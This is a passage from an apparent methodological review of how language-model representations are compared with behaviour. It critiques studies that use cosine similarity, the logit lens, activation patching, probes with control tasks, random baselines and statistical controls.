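Here w is the word and c is the text before it. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

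Surprisal describes a single word. To compare all the predictions that a model makes after two texts, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_i)

P_i is the probability of token i after the first text, and Q_i is its probability after the second. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after one text and 0.2 and 0.8 after the other. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.83. The divergence is 0 only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so the divergence can be large for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as a noun usually following one text and a verb the other.

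A researcher can also ask the model a question, such as how similar two uses of a word are. Its answers are easy to compare with people's, but they depend on the wording of the prompt.

Both methods can only show that behaviour and similarity go together, so researchers also use interventions such as activation patching.

### Similarity ratings and forced choices

In *Lost in Disambiguation*, Capone and colleagues (2024) had instruction-tuned models rate similarity for ambiguous words. The ratings agreed moderately with people's ratings, but only weakly with the cosine similarities between the models' own embeddings. The models therefore seemed to distinguish senses that the cosine similarities did not clearly separate.

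Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, found closer agreement for separate words. They tested eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common English nouns. Each trial of a forced-choice task presented one noun with 16 others, and the model picked the two most closely related to it. It took 313 trials to compare a noun with all the others in the vocabulary. In a free-association task, the model listed five words associated with a noun, and did this 126 times for each noun.

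Schiekiera and colleagues measured how similar a model's responses to each pair of nouns were, then correlated these similarities with the cosines between the nouns' centred hidden states. Averaged over models, layers and ways of extracting the vectors, the correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. Both comparisons used the same hidden states, so a weak correlation between behaviour and embeddings can result from the choice of task. They think free association gave a weaker correlation because the model could answer with any word, which left few shared responses to compare.

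Much of the agreement reflects similarities common to many models. A model's similarities correlated at 0.74 with the average similarities from the seven other models, far more strongly than with its own behaviour. To see what behaviour added, the researchers predicted the cosines for nouns left out of the training data. Static embeddings, BERT and the other models together explained 56.9% of the variation, and adding both kinds of behaviour raised this to 58.7%.

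These results are compatible with those of Capone and colleagues. Most pairs among 5,000 nouns are unrelated, so a model can produce a fair correlation just by separating broad topics. Telling apart two uses of an ambiguous word requires a finer distinction. Fodor and colleagues' sentence ratings showed the same contrast, with agreement over all pairs hiding errors on the pairs that tested for roles.

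### One word in two contexts, layer by layer

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) propose an explanation for the mismatch that Capone and colleagues found. They studied three left-to-right models: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters, 12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). Some of their test words were homonyms such as "bank", which have unrelated meanings. Others, such as "mouse" and "cloud", had gained a new meaning through technology or slang.

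The researchers started with 190 sentence pairs for homonyms and 97 for words with shifted meanings. A language model drafted the sentences and the researchers edited them. For each model tested, they kept only the pairs whose next-word predictions had a KL divergence above 0.5. This left 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 shifted-meaning pairs.

At each layer, the researchers measured the cosine distance between the ambiguous word's hidden states in the two contexts. To see how the predictions developed, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They then computed the KL divergence between the probabilities for the two contexts.

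The table gives the results for homonyms, as means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models. Because some divergences in the larger models were infinite or extreme, the researchers ranked them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Cosine distance | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 Small | KL divergence | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
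| Llama-3.2-3B | Cosine distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | KL divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Cosine distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | KL divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

In all three models, the embeddings of a word's two uses were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer together in the late ones, while the models' predictions for the two uses kept diverging. Words with shifted meanings showed the same pattern. Scott and colleagues conclude that late layers preserve the distinction between senses in a form that cosine similarity increasingly misses.

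They also write that the predictions differed most where the vectors were closest, but the table does not support this. The distance in the late layers was smaller than in the middle layers but no smaller than in the early layers, and in GPT-2 it was more than twice as large as in the early layers. In Qwen2.5-32B, the distance rose again in the last layer to 0.50, which was not significantly different from the distance in other layers.

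### Does the distance shrink because of the senses?

To check that the distances reflected meaning, Scott and colleagues compared them with distances for words in reordered sentences. For example, they measured how far "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" was from "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat", where the word changes position and role but keeps its sense. They did this only in Llama-3.2-3B and only for cosine distance.

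| Llama-3.2-3B | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Reordered sentences | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |

The distances for homonyms were much larger in every layer, and the researchers conclude that position and grammatical role alone cannot explain them. That is reasonable, but the control does not account for different neighbouring words. The two "cat" sentences share all their words, while the homonym sentences share very few, as in "The grizzly bear caught salmon in the stream" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". Two uses of "bear" for the animal might be just as far apart if the sentences around them differed as much.

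In the reordered control sentences, the distance rose and then fell, as it did for the homonyms. From the middle to the late layers, it fell by 15% for the control and 12% for the homonyms. Because this decrease occurs even when a word keeps its sense, it may have little to do with ambiguity.

The decrease could come from a change in how similar all vectors are. Scott and colleagues did not subtract a baseline for random words, but they argue that this does not affect their conclusion, because anisotropy in left-to-right models peaks in the middle layers, where they found the largest distances. However, the studies they cite for this peak measured the share of variance along one direction rather than the average cosine. Ethayarajh found that the average cosine between random words in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last layer.

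The distance between random words fell from about 0.4 to nearly 0. Over roughly the same layers of GPT-2, Scott and colleagues found that the distance between two uses of a homonym fell only from 0.215 to 0.167. The two studies used different sentences, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the two uses may have moved further apart, relative to random words, towards the end of the model. Measuring the random-word baseline for each layer on the same sentences could settle this.

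### What the logit lens can distort

Training fits the output matrix to vectors from the last layer. An earlier layer may contain the same information along other directions, which the matrix does not convert into sensible predictions. The model may therefore already distinguish the two contexts in an early layer where the KL divergence is low. Some of the rise in KL divergence across layers may occur because the hidden states gradually take the form the output matrix requires.

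Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the raw logit lens can be unreliable for some models. They chose not to use an alternative, the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction to each layer, because recent work suggests that it tends to skip intermediate computation and predict the model's final output.

The lengths of the hidden states may also cause a problem. A transformer normalises the last hidden state before applying the output matrix, but Scott and colleagues describe applying the matrix directly to the hidden state. Without normalisation, longer hidden states produce more extreme probabilities. Suppose one context gives two tokens the scores 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 1. The KL divergence is 0.46. If both hidden states become ten times as long, the scores also grow tenfold and the divergence rises to about 10, but the cosine between the hidden states stays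 the same.

Hidden states tend to grow longer in late layers, so this could produce much of the rise in divergence. The size of the reported values also suggests this. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 16.45 means that tokens likely after one use of the word are typically about 14 million times less likely after the other. That is hard to believe for ordinary sentences, where words like "and" or "is" can follow a noun in either sense.

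### Sentences chosen because the predictions differ

Scott and colleagues selected pairs whose predictions already differed, so the experiment can show only what the vectors look like when the two senses of a word lead to different predictions, not how often they do. The selection criterion may also favour differences in grammar over differences in sense. For example, in "She will see you tomorrow morning" and "Her will is very strong indeed", a verb like "see" is likely after the first "will" but not after the second, regardless of whether the model represents the second as meaning determination.

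Some sentence pairs cannot test the effect of context. The three models read from left to right, and the sentences "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" don't differ until after "pen", so the vectors for "pen" must be identical in every layer. The same is true of "cast" in "They have a cast for acting" and "They have a cast for healing". All three models' test sets include both pairs. The next-word predictions at "pen" and "cast" are also identical, so the researchers must have checked the divergence of at least some pairs at a later word.

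In other pairs, the words before the ambiguous word differ but do not settle its meaning. In a sentence that begins "The bank of the river", the model computes the vector for "bank" from "The bank" alone, which could also refer to a savings bank. Comparing this vector with the one from "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" therefore compares two sentence openings rather than a riverbank with a financial institution. A better set of sentences would put the words that settle the meaning before the ambiguous word, as in "Beside the river, we sat on the bank".

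### Activation patching, step by step

The logit lens experiment is correlational, so Scott and colleagues used activation patching on a separate set of sentences to test whether the hidden states affect the output. The ambiguous word had to be at the same position in both sentences, as in "The local bank holds my money" and "The steep bank holds the water". The predictions also had to differ more strongly, with a KL divergence above 1 and less than 40% overlap between the most likely tokens. This left 66 to 86 homonym pairs and 25 to 36 pairs with shifted meanings, depending on the model.

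For each pair and each layer, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the model on the donor sentence and save the hidden state of "bank" at the chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the recipient sentence up to the same layer.
3. Replace the recipient's hidden state for "bank" with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers process the altered states as usual.
5. Compare the resulting predictions with the model's normal predictions for both sentences.

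The researchers then repeated the procedure with the donor and recipient swapped. They first measured how many of the ten most likely tokens after patching were also among the donor's top ten. For homonyms, the overlap was 23% to 34% with patches in early layers, 66% to 79% in middle layers and 95% to 97% in late layers.

They also calculated a ratio that they call swap effectiveness:

E = D(P_patched ‖ P_recipient) / D(P_patched ‖ P_donor)

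The numerator measures how far the predictions have moved from the recipient's normal predictions, and the denominator measures how far they still are from the donor's. If the patch has no effect, the numerator is 0 and so is the ratio. At 1, the patched predictions are equally far from both. If the model fully adopts the donor's predictions, the denominator is 0 and the ratio is infinite. (The paper's prose describes the denominator as the divergence between the two unpatched contexts, but full adoption would then give a ratio of about 1, and the reported values are much higher.)

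For homonyms in GPT-2, the median ratio was 0.11 to 0.14 in early layers, 22 to 25 in middle layers and 820 to 1,033 in late layers. The other models showed a similar increase. Very high ratios are less dramatic than they look because their denominators are close to 0. If the patched predictions diverge from the recipient's by 2, reducing their divergence from the donor's from 0.02 to 0.002 raises the ratio from 100 to 1,000, although the predictions hardly change.

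Scott and colleagues consider the late-layer result causal evidence that the hidden states determine the output even though they have become more similar. But the design of the model guarantees most of this result. The output at a word depends only on that word's last-layer hidden state, so replacing it with the donor's must produce exactly the donor's predictions, even if the two vectors have a cosine of 0.9999. Scott and colleagues must have measured the predictions at the patched word, because a patch in the last layer cannot affect any later word.

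The middle layers provide a better test. After a patch there, "bank" can still attend to the recipient's earlier words, such as "steep", in many later layers, but the predictions mostly followed the donor. By the middle of the network, the hidden state therefore already contains much of the contextual information the model uses to predict the next word. When the patch is made in an early layer, later layers seem to overwrite it with information from the recipient sentence.

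In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues set the hidden states at one layer to zero and measured the effect on later layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cosine distance between the two contexts fell by less than 15%, while the divergence between their predictions fell by 95% to 100%. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-32B, the two measures fell more closely together. The researchers could not explain why Llama differed. An all-zero hidden state never occurs in normal use, so the experiment may reveal little about how the model ordinarily distinguishes the contexts.

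### When word relatedness explains the behaviour too

A model's predictions and its cosines may agree because the same rival cause is responsible for both. *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?* (Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen, 2023) examines a case where this seems likely. It builds on a Dutch experiment in which people listened to a story about a peanut that sings, dances and has just met a girl. The experimenters recorded the N400, a brain response that is usually stronger for less expected words. After the story, "The peanut was in love" produced a weaker N400 than "The peanut was salted".

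A common explanation is that listeners update a mental model of the situation and start to treat the peanut as a living being. Michaelov and colleagues tested whether systems without an explicit model of this kind show the same effect. They gave six Dutch language models 60 such stories, each with two endings, and measured the surprisal of the critical word with and without the story. Without the story, words like "salted" had lower surprisal than words like "in love" in all six models. With the story, this difference disappeared in four models and reversed in the two versions of GPT-2.

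They then tried a much simpler method, averaging the static vectors of all the words before the critical word and calculating the cosine distance between this average and the critical word's vector. Such an average ignores word order and cannot represent who is singing. Yet in two of the three sets of vectors, the story reversed the preference as it had in people, because "in love" is closer than "salted" to words like "singing", "crazy" and "cute".

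A researcher might find that the story also moves the contextual embedding of "peanut" closer to that of "singer". The story's romantic vocabulary could cause both this shift and the change in the model's predictions, so their agreement would not show that the model represents the peanut as alive. A control story could use the same vocabulary about a singer who falls in love while eating an ordinary peanut. If the model still assigned the higher probability to "The peanut was in love", word relatedness would be the better explanation.

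### Impossible events and unlikely ones

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model gives a possible sentence a higher probability than an impossible one containing a word more closely related to the context. The two sentences in each pair differ by one word, as in "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest" and the same sentence with "medication" in place of "guest". The first sentence describes something unusual but possible, while the second is impossible even though "medication" is closely related to "cure" and "disease".

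The study used 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin pairs for each comparison. It tested 35 models without instruction tuning, from families such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. When the possible sentence was typical ("discovered by the doctor"), the models usually preferred it to an impossible one, though less reliably if the impossible word was related to the context. On pairs like "guest" and "medication", the study tested only the models trained on Mandarin, and all of them scored at or below chance in both languages.

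Larger models did not do better on these pairs. In ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy never rose above chance during training, although it generally improved on the other comparisons. A separate analysis of the English sentences found that relatedness, typicality and word frequency each affected which sentence a model gave the higher probability. Some of the rival explanations for cosine similarity therefore also apply to sentence probability.

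It would still be a mistake to conclude that the models did not distinguish possible events from impossible ones. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the distinction in the hidden states. For pairs of sentences from two categories, such as possible and impossible, they subtracted one full-stop vector from the other and averaged the differences:

v = (1/n) Σ_j (h_j⁺ − h_j⁻)

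To classify a new pair, they computed the dot product of each sentence's vector with v and checked which product was higher. They found the directions with one set of sentences and tested them on three other sets. Michaelov and colleagues took their English sentences from one of these three, which includes pairs where relatedness favours the wrong answer.

In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or outperformed sentence probability on average, including on the misleading pairs. They worked less well in smaller models. So a larger model's hidden states can distinguish the categories more reliably than its sentence probabilities do. If a researcher judged the embeddings by those probabilities, an embedding that correctly separated possible from impossible events could appear wrong.

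The directions found by Lepori and colleagues are probes. They show that the distinction can be recovered from the model's hidden states, but not that the embeddings of two possible events have a high cosine similarity. The researchers also report preliminary evidence that changing hidden states along these directions can steer the text a model generates.

### Different measures of the same model

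Different measures can also give different results on whether a model represents who did what to whom. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) compared surprisal, probes and attention in versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa. One of its 120 sentence pairs contains the phrases "which customer the waitress served" and "which waitress the customer served". The words are the same, but only the first phrase describes what normally happens in a restaurant. A model that uses these roles in its predictions should give "served" a lower probability, and so a higher surprisal, in the second phrase.

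Swapping the roles had a smaller effect on surprisal than replacing one of the nouns with an unsuitable one. GPT-2 Small was not sensitive to the swap. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the verb's vector whether the verb suited its context. For the swapped sentences, accuracy was close to chance in GPT-2 Small, about 70% in GPT-2 Medium and BERT-large, and up to 90% in RoBERTa-large, where it fell to about 70% in the last layers. A researcher who relied only on the final predictions might therefore miss information that was easier to recover from earlier layers.

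GPT-2 Small nevertheless has an attention head that seems to identify the subject. In the plausible sentences, this head's attention from the verb had an average weight of 0.53 on the subject and 0.18 on the object. The weights were almost the same in the implausible sentences. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model distinguishes the roles but makes little use of them when it represents the verb. However, a head that gives more weight to nearby words could produce the same result without representing roles. In the example, "waitress" comes directly before "served", while "customer" is further away. They also chose this head because it gave the subject the most attention.

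Another set of sentences compares "The hearty meal was devoured" with "The hearty meal was devouring". All the models had a large difference in surprisal, and the probes were almost perfectly accurate. But the verb always ends in "-ed" in one condition and "-ing" in the other. A probe only has to detect the ending, and a model may have learned only that some endings are more common in such phrases. The models' predictions and their vectors both distinguish the two conditions, but neither result shows that the model represents the meal as the thing eaten.

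### Changing one property at a time

Unlike cosine similarity or a matching pattern of predictions, an intervention can show that the model uses something in a vector. But patching replaces the whole vector. When Scott and colleagues move the vector for "bank" from a sentence about money to one about a river, they also move traces of the neighbouring words, the topic, the grammar and predictions about what comes next. Any of these could change the output.

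As a control, a researcher could patch "bank" from one river sentence into another, choosing sentences that differ in wording as much as the river and money sentences do. If this changed the predictions just as much, a difference in sense would not be needed to explain the original effect. The researcher could also measure how much a patch increases the probability of particular words, such as "loan" relative to "fishing", instead of measuring changes across the whole vocabulary. That would exclude changes that affect only grammatical words like "of" and "to", although the topic could still influence the result.

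The researcher could also replace only part of the vector. Let r be the recipient's hidden state, d the donor's, and u a direction of length 1 that distinguishes the two senses in other sentences. The new state is

r′ = r + [u · (d − r)] u

This gives the recipient the donor's value along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Suppose the first coordinate encodes sense and the second topic, with recipient r = (2, 1), donor d = (−1, 4) and u = (1, 0). Replacing the whole vector gives (−1, 4), which changes both sense and topic. Replacing only the part along u gives (−1, 1), which changes only the sense.

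In a real model, the researcher does not know in advance what u encodes. If all the sentences used to find u pair the financial sense of "bank" with talk of money, u may encode the topic as well as the sense. The sentences therefore need the same controls as a test of cosine similarity, such as a text about money that mentions a riverbank. An equally large change along a random direction is also a useful comparison, because almost any large enough change to a hidden state will affect the output. Tang and colleagues' removal of a single tag and the neuron ablations in GPT-2 are more specific than whole-vector patching because they change less of what the model has computed.

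## Baselines, statistical controls and what they leave open

Random-word averages and changes along random directions are both baselines. They show what results to expect without the property under study. Researchers can also test how much of a result a simpler explanation can account for. If word counts or random labels produce nearly the same pattern as a model's embeddings, the pattern is weak evidence that the model represents anything more.

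### Static vectors and scrambled prompts

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested whether different language models arrange words in the same way. They put about 300 words into six short prompts, such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving" followed by the word. They then used CKA to compare the similarities among the words in one model with those in another. Across 23 models with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters, CKA at matching depths was above 0.7 for most of the model pairs they plotted.

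Models could agree like this just because they all learned which words occur together. Hu and colleagues therefore compared each language model with word2vec and GloVe. As a second baseline, they shuffled the words of the prompts but kept the tokens and their positions. Agreement between two language models given normal prompts was much higher than in either baseline, and the gap between normal and shuffled prompts widened in deeper layers. The researchers conclude that co-occurrence statistics cannot explain the agreement.

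The shuffled prompts suggest that coherent context contributes to the agreement between models. However, models rarely see jumbled text in training, and they may agree less on it because each processes it differently. The static baseline is even weaker evidence. Word2vec learns from only a few words on either side, so two language models could agree with each other more than with word2vec because both learned richer statistics of the same kind.

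Some of the models are also closely related. Three came from pruning and distilling a larger Mistral model, and the six Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order. A stricter test would leave out pairs from the same family and check whether the remaining pairs still agree after the researchers remove what word2vec predicts.

### Token counts and brain activity

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, compared the brain activity of eight people looking at photographs with language models processing captions of the same photographs. The models' similarities between captions matched brain activity mainly in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, an area towards the side and back of the brain that responds to people and animals.

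Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla then replaced each caption's embedding with counts of how often each token occurs in it. These counts ignore word order, so "a man walks a dog" and "a dog walks a man" get the same counts. The token counts matched the same brain area, and the strength of this match correlated at 0.78 with that of the models' first layers and at 0.68 with that of their best layers. The researchers conclude that the agreement between language models and this area largely reflects which words the captions contain.

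A correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so the embeddings may still add something. One could test whether they still match the brain data after removing the token-count similarities. Token counts also carry some meaning, since a caption containing "dog" usually describes a photograph of a dog. The baseline therefore suggests that the match does not require a representation of who walks whom, but the match could still reflect what is in the picture.

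### Categories made of random words

Testing a method on random categories shows what it finds when there is no concept to find. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* uses this test to re-examine a result from 2024. Park, Choe and colleagues whitened the output vectors of Gemma and used them to compute vectors for many categories. The vector for "animal" was at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", which they took as a sign of how the model represents hierarchies.

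The critique applied the same code to categories of unrelated words, such as one beginning with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found the same right angles. It also found them for real animal categories after replacing the trained output vectors with random numbers.

A small example explains why. Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, a to f, and whitening has put their vectors at right angles to each other, each with length 1. If a category's vector is the average of its tokens, the made-up category {a, b, c} and its subcategory {a} have the vectors

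(1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Their difference is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with the first vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The dot product is also 0 for any other grouping of the letters. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the vectors exactly orthogonal. But the cosine between two random vectors of 2,000 numbers has a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so most pairs will be nearly orthogonal.

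After whitening, a cosine near 0 between two concepts needs no explanation. The critique found that words for joy were nearly at right angles to the direction for sadness, although one might expect opposites to have a negative cosine.

A reader's comment on the critique also points out that the plots show each category's words along directions computed from those same words, so random categories could hardly have looked different from real ones. It would be better to test the directions on words left out of the calculation. A direction computed from half of the mammals should also pick out the other half, while a direction computed from half of a random category should not.

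### Control tasks for probes

Random labels can also show how much a probe memorises. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo's vectors. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was given a random part of speech that stayed the same for every occurrence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar does not help predict these labels, so the probe has to learn them word by word. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task.

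| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large network could have achieved its score mostly by memorising words. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

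The same point makes selectivity harder to interpret. The random label depends only on the word, so a vector that makes the word easy to identify gives the probe most of what it needs. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task comes only from the probe. Its prompting method reached 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

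Selectivity can be negative even for information that the vectors contain. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found this for the distance between a word and the word it grammatically depends on. That distance varies with the sentence, and the probes recovered it less well than a random label attached to the word. In other tasks in the same study, the test items did not occur in the training data, so the control probe could not succeed. Its score was below zero, which made the selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

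A control task also needs inputs that recur. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the method as assigning random labels to inputs. A probe can only guess the random label of an input it has not seen. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gave each test question a random answer from A to D. If each question occurs only once, a control probe should score about 25% on held-out questions however much it can memorise, so comparing a probe with this control adds little to comparing it with chance.

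A control with randomized labels should preserve the pattern that the rival explanation depends on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success or failure from hidden states at different positions. Success rates differed by position, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so position alone cannot explain their performance.

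*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The message is shorter when a simple rule gives the labels than when the probe has to memorise a long list of words, so the measure takes into account the effort behind a probe's accuracy.

### Removing the effect of wording

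When a researcher cannot balance a rival cause between conditions, an alternative is to measure it and remove its effect statistically. Feng, Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, did this for a questionnaire with 38 items on nine topics. They used a text embedding model to compute a vector for each item, and measured how much closer items on the same topic were than items on different topics:

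C = (S_within − S_between) / SD

S_within and S_between are the average similarities, and SD is the standard deviation of all the similarities. Items on the same topic often repeat the same phrases, so wording alone could produce a high C. The researchers therefore predicted each cosine similarity from shared words, shared letter sequences and text length. They calculated C for the predicted similarities and for what remained after subtracting these predictions from the actual similarities. They also had a language model write 30 paraphrases of each item and averaged the paraphrases' vectors.

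| Similarities | C | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original items | 1.056 | 100% |
| Predicted from wording alone | 0.876 | 82.9% |
| Effect of wording removed | 0.668 | 63.3% |
| Paraphrases | 0.884 | 83.7% |

The second and third shares add up to more than 100% because each C uses the standard deviation of its own similarities. This means they do not split the original result into a part due to wording and a part due to meaning.

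Feng and colleagues also tested whether each C was higher than chance by shuffling the topic labels 5,000 times. All the values were significant (p < 0.001), including the one predicted from wording alone, so a significant result in this test rules out chance but not the confound.

The 63.3% could underestimate or overestimate what meaning contributes. Questions about recycling contain the word "recycling" because of their topic, so removing the effect of shared words also removes some of the meaning. But the wording features may miss similarities such as a common sentence structure, which would remain in the result. Paraphrasing does not depend on a list of features, but its effect varied greatly, with individual topics keeping between 24% and 135% of their original contrast.

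### When the confound is measured with error

Statistical control fully removes a confound's effect only if the researcher measures the confound without error. Suppose topic overlap correlates at 0.7 with both cosines and human ratings, and nothing else links the two. Cosines and ratings then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and controlling for true topic overlap would reduce this correlation to 0.

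In practice, the researcher has only a measure of topic overlap, such as one person's judgments. The measure's reliability is the proportion of its variance that reflects the true value, with the rest being random error. *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* gives a formula for the partial correlation when the confound's measure has reliability q:

r = (r_ch − q r_ct r_ht) / √((1 − q r_ct²)(1 − q r_ht²))

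As before, c stands for cosines, h for human ratings and t for topic. With q = 0.6, the result is

(0.49 − 0.6 × 0.49) / (1 − 0.6 × 0.49) = 0.196 / 0.706 ≈ 0.28

So the researcher would still find a correlation of 0.28 after controlling for topic, and might attribute it to a shared sensitivity to meaning. If the topic measure had a reliability of 0.8, the correlation would be 0.16, and it would fall to 0.05 only with a reliability of about 0.95.

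*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and over 120 days their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, controlling for the ratings left a significant but spurious correlation 92% of the time.

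Collecting more data makes such errors more likely, because smaller leftover correlations become detectable in a larger sample. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that explicitly include measurement error. A simpler check is to calculate how unreliable the measure would have to be to explain the whole result.

A count of shared words is only a proxy for whatever aspect of wording affects the vectors, which may include word fragments, word order or spelling. Although a computer makes no random errors in counting, the part the count misses has the same effect as measurement error. Similarly, when Houghton and colleagues used a linear map to estimate what the preceding words contribute, anything the map failed to capture stayed in the part they attributed to the word.

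### Why 9,591 pairs are not 9,591 observations

A set of n items forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so even small experiments produce thousands of similarities. Treating each pair as an independent observation can make weak evidence look much stronger than it is.

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, for example, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven commercial models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to keep focusing on their own focus, then asked each to describe its current state in five adjectives. One control prompt asked for a history of the Roman Empire instead. The average cosine similarity between descriptions was 0.657 after the self-referential prompt and 0.628 after the history prompt. A t-test on 9,591 and 8,646 pairs gave t = 15.8 and p = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵⁵.

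The 9,591 and 8,646 pairs seem to come from 139 and 132 descriptions, since 139 × 138/2 = 9,591 and 132 × 131/2 = 8,646. Each of the 139 descriptions appears in 138 pairs, so one unusual description lowers all 138 of its cosines.

To estimate how much this matters, suppose the cosine between descriptions i and j is

s_ij = μ + u_i + u_j + e_ij

Here u_i is how typical description i is, with variance σ², and e_ij is specific to the pair. The variance of the average cosine is then approximately 4σ²/n. If the u terms account for half of the variation among pairs, each cosine has a variance of 4σ². The t-test divides this by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, which makes the variance of the average too small by a factor of (n − 1)/2, or 69 for 139 descriptions. The true standard error would be about eight times as large, and t would fall from 15.8 to about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold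 for significance.

The real share of the u terms is unknown, so this is only an illustration. Under the same assumption, the comparisons with the study's two other control prompts would still have t values above 4. But descriptions from one model also tend to resemble each other, which would weaken all the results further.

A permutation test over descriptions would avoid these assumptions. For each model, the researcher would randomly reassign its descriptions to the two prompts and recalculate the difference between the average cosines. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one. Descriptions have to be reassigned within each model, or differences between models would distort the result.

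The test should also use only pairs of descriptions from different models. Berg and colleagues interpret their result as convergence between independently trained models, but they averaged over all pairs. With 20 descriptions from each of seven models, about one pair in seven consists of two descriptions from the same model.

The vectors came from a separate OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-3-large, which processed the adjectives that the models wrote. Even significantly high cosines would therefore show similarity between the adjectives, not between the models' internal states. Berg and colleagues suggest that this similarity may reveal a shared configuration of internal representations, but the prompt repeats "focus" and mentions "the present state", which could lead any model to adjectives like "focused" and "present". A control prompt could test this by using the same vocabulary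 to describe focusing a camera.

### Choosing the layer, the pooling and the measure

Researchers also have to decide which layer to examine, how to combine the tokens of a text and how to measure similarity. With 12 layers, three ways of combining tokens and four measures, there are 144 possible analyses. If there is no real effect, about seven of them will be significant at the 5% level, and a researcher who reports only the best one will usually report a false positive.

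In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied this problem in comparisons between models. The hypothesis is that neural networks' representations converge as the networks improve, even between models of images and models of text. Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest similarity score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their highest score tends to be larger even when the vectors are random.

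CKA also has a chance level well above 0 when the vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of items. This may have inflated Mitra and Kumar's near-perfect CKA for English and French, because some of their sentence pairs had very few matched tokens and the model's vectors have 4,096 dimensions.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which image goes with which caption, apply the same shuffle to every layer, and again take the highest score. Repeating this gives the range of highest scores expected by chance. The correction has to include the choice of layer, because correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still produced inflated scores.

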